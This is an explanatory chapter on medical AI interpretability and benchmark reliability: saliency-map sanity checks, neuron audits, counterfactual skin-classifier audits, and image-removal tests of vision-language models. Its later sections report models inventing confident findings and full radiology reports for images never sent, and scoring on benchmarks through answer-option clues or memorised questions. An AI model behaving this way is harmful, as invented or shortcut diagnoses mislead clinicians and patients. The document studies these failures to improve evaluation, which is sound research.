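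In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour was mostly unnecessary. Cammarata estimated from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output, taken separately) have one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated jobs turned out to have jobs with a common origin. For example, one neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence.

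A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even on its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change. Some of the gap must also come from how "interpretable" is defined, because the share depends on how many weak responses auditors count and what they accept as a single job for a neuron. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises against reading the 90% as a precise figure.

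Other groups have reached compatible results by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a language model's behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

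These results weaken the claim that neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but they do not make a large network's answer readable. Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually has to lose many neurons before it gets a fact wrong, so facts are spread out even if the neurons involved represent related ideas. The number of neurons involved is another obstacle. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, silenced the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs they studied in one model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token and the largest about 286,000, which is too many for a doctor to read through even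 if every neuron had a perfect label.

Concepts may also be crowded together elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this in the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, where the need for compression is greater. All of these studies used general-purpose models, not ones built to read scans or records. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the companies involved knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with undisclosed designs.

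Anthropic's interpretability team has become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team used to aim mainly to break models into components and describe how these interact, but has shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

### Labels and confirmed features

A label attached to a neuron or feature is a hypothesis that researchers can test with increasing rigour. They can check whether the label predicts new activations, or change the feature inside the model and see whether the output changes as the label implies. In biology, they can also test it with laboratory experiments.

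Much of Cammarata's audit is careful labelling. Tigges and colleagues went further by testing written descriptions of neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a second model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. Research agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results confirm what activates a neuron. To find out what neurons do, Shone and Dunlap switched them off or moved their outputs to other layers. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

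Biological models also need the laboratory step. Goodfire has applied feature methods to DNA models from the Arc Institute, a research organisation, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Suppose a feature in such a model switches on wherever a gene begins. Comparing it with a map of known genes would support the label, and if suppressing it changed the model's predictions, that would show that the model uses it. But where biologists have not yet found a gene, somebody would still have to test the sequence in living cells to establish that the feature marks anything real there. Similarly, a pathology feature labelled "aggressive tumour" needs patients' outcomes to support it.

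### Gradients and Shapley values on the toy network

Most explanation tools in medicine relate a network's output directly to its input, without describing what the neurons in between compute. A doctor who asks why a network diagnosed pneumonia may want to know where in the X-ray the evidence lay, what the network computed from it, or whether that computation makes medical sense. A map of the X-ray addresses only the first question. Any one of these answers can be available without the others. For example, Caruana's team could see exactly how their readable model treated asthma, but they still needed medical knowledge to recognise the danger.

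The simplest map is gradient saliency. The tool takes a trained network and one image, and works out how much the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

This is the same backpropagation that training uses, but applied to the pixels instead of the parameters. Software then colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

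In the toy network, on the film with both a patch and a token, the gradient is $2\times2 - 4\times1 = 0$ for the patch and $2\times3 - 4\times2 = -2$ for the token. Taken literally, these values mean that the patch does not matter and the token counts against pneumonia, but removing the token would lower the score from 1 to −1. The gradient is correct, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes, and this network's response changes direction over larger ones.

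Integrated gradients try to fix this. The tool starts from a baseline image $\bar x$, such as a black film, brightens it in small steps until it becomes the real one, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar x) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(\bar x + \alpha (x - \bar x)\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the $n$ input features, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The value for feature $i$ averages what it adds over every order in which the features could arrive:

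$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

With two features, the Shapley values can be calculated by hand. Adding the patch first raises the score from −3 to −1, a gain of 2. Adding it after the token doesn't change the score, so the patch's Shapley value is the average of 2 and 0, which is 1. Adding the token raises the score by 4 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes after the patch, so its value is 3. The two values add up to 4, the difference in score between the blank film and this one.

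| Tool | Cloudy patch | Metal token |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients (from a blank film) | 1.87 | 2.13 |
| Shapley value (from a blank film) | 1 | 3 |

All of these rows are correct, but the tools measure different quantities. A reader who saw only one row would conclude, depending on the row, that the patch was irrelevant, almost as important as the token, or a third as important.

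The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose every film at a hospital has a token, so the analyst uses a film with a token and clear lungs as the baseline. This network gives that film the same score as the film being explained, so both Shapley values become zero. The analyst would correctly learn that the patch made no difference at this hospital, but would see no sign of the token's large effect.

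Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and an X-ray has many thousands of pixels, so practical software groups pixels and estimates the values from a sample of subsets. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* used SHAP, the most popular such package, in this way to map which regions of an X-ray contributed to a network's decision about the body part shown. Hiding a group of pixels also produces an image unlike any real X-ray, so the network's score for it may mean little.

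### Maps that survive the destruction of the network

Grad-CAM, the tool that appears most often in medical imaging papers, works on a deeper layer than the pixels. In an image network, the last layers before the final score hold a stack of small grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$, and each grid records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted grids and drops the negative values:

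$$M = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Software stretches the resulting grid over the original image as a heat map. The grid is often only about seven cells wide, so the map is blurry and a small nodule may occupy a fraction of one cell. Other methods, such as guided backpropagation, produce finer images. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative values to zero as they pass back through the network, which gives crisp outlines.

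The crispness of a saliency map turned out to be a poor guide to how well it explains a network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map meant to explain a trained network should change if the network loses what it learned. They replaced an image network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output, and made a new map at each stage. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, hardly changed, even when the network was entirely random.

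Integrated gradients gave an intermediate result. With the random network, the map still showed the outline of the bird in the test picture, but the signs of its values no longer matched those in the original map, so pixels that had counted for the answer might now count against it. A person looking at the map would probably not have noticed the change.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. Guided backpropagation again highlighted plausible parts of the image. If a map looks much the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain how the network relates scans to diagnoses. The team noticed that such maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

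The pictures used may have made the test unfair. When one object fills most of the image, a trained network and a random one both respond to its outline, so their maps look alike whichever method produced them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each picture and made only one of them determine the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one, so it passed. The plain gradient also passed. A map that does not depend on the network still cannot explain it, but whether a method passes depends on the task, so a hospital cannot assume that a result from photographs of birds applies to medical images.

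### Tests on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran the test and three others on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to detect pneumothorax and pneumonia, made saliency maps with eight methods, and compared the maps with the outlines or boxes that marked the disease. The score below runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the brightest pixels lie inside the marked area and cover it.

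| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| The same average outline for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| A network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The most informative comparison is with the average outline, which marks where the disease tended to be in earlier films and uses no information about the patient or the network. Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, clearly outperformed it.

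XRAI, the method that found disease best, failed the randomisation test on both diseases. Its maps for a network with random parameters resembled the originals more than maps of two different patients resembled each other, so it was among the methods that depended least on what the network had learned. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both diseases. Guided backpropagation had failed in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues on the same type of network, but with different pictures and a different pass mark. This difference in results fits the objection that the task matters.

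Arun and colleagues also compared maps from networks that differed only in their random starting point or in their design. No method passed all four tests. The repeatability results are harder to interpret than the others because, as D'Amour and colleagues found, two networks with equal scores may rely on different cues, in which case accurate maps of them should differ.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set to show how closely specialists normally agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the reference was 26.6% lower than the second group's, and its brightest point landed inside the outline 29.4% less often. It did worst on lung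 lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. The gap was largest for findings that were small, irregular or present in several places.

On consolidation, however, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM overlapped the reference 56.1% better than the second group of radiologists did. Its maps were also more accurate when the network was more confident, so they tend to be least reliable in the uncertain cases where a doctor might most want one.

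Both studies measure whether a map marks the disease, not whether it marks what the network used. Networks in the study by Saporta and colleagues detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 36% of the films. The map may have been wrong, or the network may have recognised these patients partly from something else in the film, in which case a correct map would score badly for showing it. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily separate these two explanations. A faithful map of a pneumothorax network that relies on chest drains would also score badly, even though it would be very useful.

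A map that looks better can score worse when it is tested against the network itself. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* restored the parts of a chest film in the order of importance given by each map, and recorded how quickly the network's prediction recovered. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for a random order, and a variant of integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.735. The study advised caution about the measure because it disagreed with the visual impression that Grad-CAM's maps were more focused. But visual impression is weak evidence, given the experiments with random networks, and neither should be used alone to choose between methods.

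A saliency map can also stay the same while the model's predictions get worse. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues made subtle changes to chest X-rays and tested a commercial prototype without access to its internal details. Its AUC fell by 8.6%, but its saliency maps were unaffected. Experts who tried to pick out the altered X-rays were right less than 44.8% of the time. A radiologist using the prototype could not have relied on either the X-ray or the map to notice that a prediction had become worse.

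Maps are still useful for raising suspicions. In the COVID-19 film study, they drew attention to the lettering, but the later swaps provided the convincing evidence.

### Networks designed to be readable

Instead of explaining a finished network, developers can restrict its design so that part of the computation is visible. A concept-based model does this by making the network pass through findings that doctors already name. During training, it receives each image with labels for those findings as well as the diagnosis. One part of the network computes a score $c_j$ for each finding, and a simple formula computes the diagnosis from those scores alone, for example

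$$s = 3\,c_{\text{cloudiness}} + 2\,c_{\text{fluid}} - 4$$

Unlike a heat map, the model lets a doctor see its score of 0.9 for fluid, compare it with the film and, if they disagree, change it to 0. This lowers $s$ by 1.8.

This method requires a large set of labelled findings and can miss cues that nobody thought to label. The network that computes the cloudiness score is still as hard to read as any other, and could compute it partly from the metal token. If developers train this network and the final formula together, the scores can carry hidden information. For example, similar films might get a cloudiness score of 0.81 at one hospital and 0.83 at another. The difference looks harmless to a doctor, but the final formula may use it.

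A related method works on existing networks. The analyst collects images with and without a concept, such as fluid, and finds the direction $v$ in one layer's outputs $h$ that best separates the two groups. Finding this direction shows only that the information is present, as it was for race in chest X-rays. The product $\frac{\partial s}{\partial h} \cdot v$ then measures whether a small step in that direction would raise the score $s$. However, if fluid and chest drains usually occur together in the analyst's images, the direction may represent either.

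Other designs make the location exact. *MedicalPatchNet* divides a chest film into patches, scores each one separately and combines the scores, so each patch's contribution is part of the computation and doesn't have to be estimated afterwards. It was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network of similar design. Its AUC was 0.907 against 0.908 over ten findings. Over all fourteen findings in the dataset, its AUC was 0.902 against 0.911, and its sensitivity was 3.5 percentage points lower. A radiologist can trust such a map to show where the score came from. But it would mark a high-scoring patch the same way whether the patch contained the token or the pneumonia, so a person would have to notice the difference.

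### An audit of skin-image classifiers

A heat map that covers a mole does not show whether the network responded to the mole's colour, border or texture, because all three occupy the same pixels. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used altered pictures, called counterfactuals, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, which was published in a journal in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

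They audited five classifiers: a reproduction of the network by Esteva and colleagues, an academic system called ModelDerm, a competition-style model, and two publicly available smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained a second network to turn a photograph of a lesion into two realistic variants, one that the classifier rated as benign and one that it rated as malignant. The training penalised changes that did not move the classifier's output in the intended direction. They trained separate networks for photographs taken with and without a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, making ten in total.

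Two dermatologists then examined thousands of pairs in random order, without knowing which picture the classifier had rated as malignant. For each pair, they recorded which picture looked more like a melanoma and how the two differed. DeGrave and colleagues counted how often each difference appeared, and in which direction.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference between paired images for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It usually moved the output towards melanoma, as it would a dermatologist's opinion. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type absent from its training data. Three classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks, another sign that specialists use. But some responded to the texture of the skin around the lesion and to the colour balance of the whole photograph. None of the five classifiers performed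 satisfactorily on the only collection known to share no images with their training data.

This is stronger evidence than a heat map can give, because the output changed when the picture changed. The evidence is weaker for any single attribute, since one pair may differ in pigment, texture and colour at once, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The counts also depend on what the drawing network tends to alter and on what dermatologists can see, so a subtle change that greatly affected the output could have gone unrecorded. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar approach for eye photographs and chest X-rays, including its use on classifiers that predict a patient's race.

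Even with a complete list of attributes, dermatologists would still have to judge which ones are medically relevant. Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so a classifier that responds to it is probably relying on a shortcut. The texture of the skin around a lesion is harder to judge, because sun damage changes it and also raises the risk of melanoma. The classifiers may have learned a real risk factor, or they may have learned which clinics photographed which patients. Telling these apart would require information about the patients' sun exposure and the source of each photograph, which the network does not contain.

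## How high examination scores hide fragile performance

A skin classifier can reach the right label by using the colour balance of a photograph. Similarly, a language model can answer an examination question correctly without using the knowledge or the image that the examiners wanted to test. The best models of September 2026 scored about 95% on licensing questions, but the score does not show how they reached their answers. To investigate this, researchers remove part of a question, such as its image or its answer options, or change a detail that should make no difference, and then check whether the score changes.

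### Clues in the question

An invented examination question reads, "A 30-year-old pet-shop worker has a cough and a fever. Here is his chest X-ray. What is the diagnosis?" The five options are psittacosis (a lung infection that people catch from birds), two other lung infections, lung cancer and a collapsed lung. Even without the X-ray, a model can use several clues. Lung cancer is rare at 30, and examiners seldom mention a patient's job unless it matters. Three of the options are infections, and people who write wrong options tend to make them resemble the right one. The model may also have memorised the answer from a website in its training data, a problem called contamination.

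A patient's age and job, the mix of answer options and a memorised answer all inflate a score that is supposed to measure how well a model reads X-rays. A good doctor would also consider age and job, but the other two clues are unavailable with a real patient.

Training does little to discourage their use. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, worked out how much higher the training loss is for the best model that ignores the image than for the best model that uses it. With $Q$ for the question, $V$ for the image and $A$ for the answer, the difference is

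$$I(A;V\mid Q) = H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,V)$$

Here $H(A\mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and $H(A\mid Q,V)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the image. Suppose that the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is yes for 90% of the training images, and that the image always determines the answer. A model that ignores the image and always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33, while a model that reads the image perfectly has a loss of 0. If yes and no were equally common, the lowest average loss without the image would be 0.69. Ignoring the image therefore adds less to the loss when answers are predictable. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so a model never learns from them to decline to answer.

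### Questions with the image removed

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested six models on image questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. When the images were first removed, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 JAMA questions, but from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions. Clinicians who rated the two sets judged that most of the JAMA questions could be answered from the text alone, so a competent doctor might also do well on them without the images.

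For the next, stricter test, the team selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image, and checked that the text gave no clues. Many asked only for the diagnosis. With five options, random guessing would score 20%. The table also shows the results after the team reordered the options.

| Model | With image | With image, options reordered | Without image | Without image, options reordered |
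|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 70.9% | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 70.3% | 37.1% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 64.0% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 58.9% | 55.4% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 46.9% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

Without the images, GPT-5 answered about 66 of the 175 questions correctly, when guessing would have given about 35. The selected questions therefore still contained clues that the clinicians had missed, or some of them were in the model's training data. With the images, GPT-5 answered another 50 correctly. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which is the safest response in a clinic but counts as a failure on the benchmark.

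### Changing the options or the image

When the options were reordered, GPT-5 answered about 10 fewer questions correctly without the image and 8 more with it. Changes of this size on 175 questions could easily be due to chance. When the models have the whole question, this test gives little support for Gu and colleagues' claim that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes".

Other evidence on the order of options is mixed. *SurgiQ* (2026) shuffled the options in a large set of surgical questions, and most of the 35 models changed little. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), the average score of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, fell from 77.3% to 38.5% over three sets of 200 questions. This large a fall is hard to reconcile with the *SurgiQ* results, and the test should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

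Replacing the wrong options had a clearer effect. Gu and colleagues exchanged them, one at a time, for irrelevant options from other questions. With the image, GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options become easy to rule out. Without the image, it fell at every step, from 37.7% to exactly the 20% expected from random guessing. The clue must therefore have been in the original combination of options. The model may have memorised that combination, or it may have exploited the way examiners choose wrong options to resemble the right one, but the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

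In another version, the team replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which is arguably the best choice for a model that has no image. Choosing "Unknown" counted as a mistake, yet four of the five models scored higher than before. They evidently treated it as another wrong answer to eliminate.

In the most striking test, the team replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers.

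The same numbers are good evidence that the models use images. A model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers. Since 83.3% of GPT-5's old answers had matched the old images, repeating them would have scored at most about 17% with the new images. GPT-5 scored three times that. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may be harder to interpret. The text also stayed the same, so a case history written for the original patient may still have favoured the original diagnosis. The models may also have memorised some of the original images.

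In a final test, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini, and some correct answers came with reasoning that described things not in the image.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to car number plates, and sent them to models without the images. When asked what tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with supporting detail. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a complete radiology report concluding that the X-ray was normal.

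The team calls a response a mirage if it describes the missing image without stating that it is missing or expressing any doubt. GPT-5 classified the responses. All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the team added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to 90–100%.

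In medicine, the invented findings were skewed towards disease. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image, without attaching any. Normal results and refusals were common, but diseases were more common in total, and they included emergencies such as a major heart attack. The team did tell the model in the prompt that one image was attached. This imitates a failed upload, which can happen in a hospital, but it also gives the model false information. In consumer chat apps, mirages were less frequent unless the user's message mentioned an attachment.

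Asadi and colleagues then gave four models six standard image and video benchmarks without the images, and computed

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were the most vulnerable. This percentage, the mirage score, does not correct for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% on it with images and guessed at random without them would get about 50% the second time, for a mirage score of 71%.

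On MedXpertQA-MM, the part of MedXpertQA that comes with images, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, a mirage score of 67%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing among five options gives

$$\frac{43.9 - 20}{65.5 - 20} \approx 53\%$$

Even after this correction, more than half of the model's advantage over guessing remained when it had no images.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

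The most extreme result in *Mirage* involves ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from the benchmark's public training set. On held-out test questions, it outperformed every leading multimodal model and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays convincingly.

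The developer released Qwen2.5-3B about nine months before the benchmark appeared, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the test questions. It must have learned regularities in how the questions were written, much as the pneumonia network learned to recognise hospitals. The experiment shows that a model can score highly on ReXVQA without any ability to read X-rays. It does not show whether radiologists are worse than a language model at reading X-rays, and the comparison was unfair to them because they had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source.

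Benchmark developers usually look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this check misses some of those questions. On all three benchmarks they tried, GPT-5.1 was less accurate with that instruction than when it received the same questions with no mention of the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, it did worse with the instruction in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

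They suggest that the model works in two modes and draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark only when it behaves as if it had an image. They did not examine the model's internal computation, and they acknowledge that this explanation is an inference. The instruction also asked the model to write a reason for its choice, which may have affected the result. Either way, a question that a model gets wrong when told to guess may still be answerable without its image.

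### What success without an image proves

If a model does well on a benchmark without seeing the images, the benchmark is a poor test of image reading, but the model may still use images when it receives them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that researchers cannot tell from an answer given with an image whether the model relied on it, so they have to infer this by comparing answers with and without the image.

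In *PathoJev* (October 2026), the smaller of two pathology models scored 94.6% on the PathVQA benchmark with images, and the larger scored 95.1%. Without images, the smaller model fell to 62.1%, but the larger one only to 86.2%. The larger model was clearly better at working out answers from the text, but it may still have analyzed the slides just as thoroughly when it had them. A test in which the image contradicts the text, such as the image swap, is more informative because the two sources lead to different answers.

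Some inferences from text alone are also sound. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the images in 60 questions from an Italian medical examination with blanks. One question described a 73-year-old man with a growing, rough, brown lesion, 3 cm across with clear margins, and several similar lesions on his trunk. GPT-4o correctly named seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, without the photographs. The description fits that diagnosis well, and many doctors would have suspected it.

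On another question, Gemini 2.0 Flash invented the appearance of two brain scans and gave the wrong answer. Its accuracy over all 60 questions hardly changed when the images were removed, falling from 83.7% to 81.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, largely because it declined to answer. A large drop can therefore reflect a model's caution rather than better use of images.

How much images matter also varies by subject. Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial models in ten domains, including chest X-rays, pathology and ordinary documents. At least one of the models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. Seeing the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

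Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. On three benchmarks, this left about a quarter of the questions, and GPT-5.1's score on MedXpertQA-MM fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. But the method also deletes lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on

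$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

of the questions, so nearly half would disappear even from a perfect benchmark. Easy questions are also more likely to disappear, which lowers the scores further. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models involved in the cleaning.

Ahmed and colleagues instead trained models to decline to answer when the image was blank or wrong. They gave the models each question with its real image, a blank image, another image of the same kind and an unrelated image. In 15 training runs on ten models, the rate of mirages on blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages occurred with images of the same kind as the right one. This weakness is important because a chest film filed in the wrong patient's record would be that kind of error. The training also made the models refuse some valid images, with rates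 of 3.5% to 25% in four runs with one model.

### "None of the other answers"

Questions without images can have the same weaknesses. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. The team argued that a model that reasons from the case should choose the new option when the original answer is missing.

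All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The other four lost between 26 and 38 percentage points. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 80.9% to 42.6%.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and the test used only 68 questions. The new version may also be harder. Examination questions often ask for the best of several reasonable options, and recognising the best one is easier than being certain that all the others are wrong. Students would probably lose marks too, but the team did not test any. Still, the results show that the original scores depended partly on the right answer being listed among the options.

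Newer models show the same dependence, since their accuracy fell when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options. The two models built for medicine, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points, against an average of about 31. Part of the general fall was unavoidable because some questions make no sense without their options, such as one that asks only which statement about a particular milk tooth is true. The fall therefore overstates the gaps in the models' medical knowledge.

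Small changes in wording usually matter less. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that rewriting medical terms had little effect on average. But in one MedQA question, renaming the diagnostic tests and the answers made it harder to match the question to its options, and models that had answered the original correctly got the reworded version wrong.

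### How much is memory?

MedQA has been public for years, so models may have been trained on its questions. Without the training data, researchers have to look for indirect signs of this contamination. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which is one such sign.

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. The strongest models succeeded for about a quarter of the questions and the weakest for 9%.

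A model could do this from memory, but it can also infer a question from distinctive options. Four drugs for the same disease, for instance, suggest a question about treating it. On average, the successful reconstructions contained only about 19% of the original's words, with rarer words counting for more, so the models seldom reproduced the text word for word.

The models scored 88.4% on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the others. Without the answer options, the scores fell to 62.9% and 48.4%, roughly doubling the gap. Memorization may explain the gap, but the familiar questions may also have been easier. Even if memorization explains the whole gap, it cannot explain most of the score, because the models did well on the much larger group of questions they could not reconstruct.

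New questions would be a better safeguard against memorisation than tests that try to detect it. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate so that models cannot have memorised it.

### Untidy patients

An examination question presents a case in medical language, with the relevant facts already selected. Models tend to do worse on tasks closer to practice. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a pronounced gap between examination scores and accuracy on decisions drawn from real hospital data. Rao and colleagues found that models were good at naming a final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible ones, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

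Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested how models handle the way patients talk. Clinicians wrote 240 cases, each in a tidy version and an altered one. Some altered versions added irrelevant details, such as a television programme or a lost insurance card. Others used everyday language, strong emotion or a jumbled order of events.

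On the tidy versions, all seven models found between 92.5% and 95% of the important facts. The team then scored the padded versions with an index:

$$MI = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{purity}}{\log_{10}(\text{tokens} + 1)}$$

Recall is the share of important facts that the model found, and purity is the share of its stated facts that were on the clinicians' list. The denominator penalises long answers. The index ranged from 0.64 to 4.98, a 7.8-fold spread among models that had looked equally good.

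Recall and purity cannot exceed 1, so the printed formula gives at most 3.3 even for a one-token answer, and about 0.5 for a 100-token answer. The reported values must therefore include some scaling that the study does not describe. If the scaling was the same for every model, the ratio still holds.

The comparison also switches measures. On the tidy cases, the models had similar recall but already differed on the index, where GPT-5 scored about 5.1 and a compressed version of Qwen3 scored 2.67. Padding widened this gap, lowering GPT-5's score by only 2%, to 4.98, and the compressed model's by 60%, to 1.06.

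Most of the spread came from three small or compressed models. The four large ones, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, ranged only from 4.01 to 4.98. When patients used everyday language, each large model reversed only 2 of its 39 correct judgements. A small Qwen3 model with extra medical training reversed 10 of its 34 correct judgements, compared with 8 of 38 before that training. In one of these cases, the model has to identify the most urgent problem for a patient who worries at length about hair loss and a scraped knee and mentions sudden chest pain in passing.

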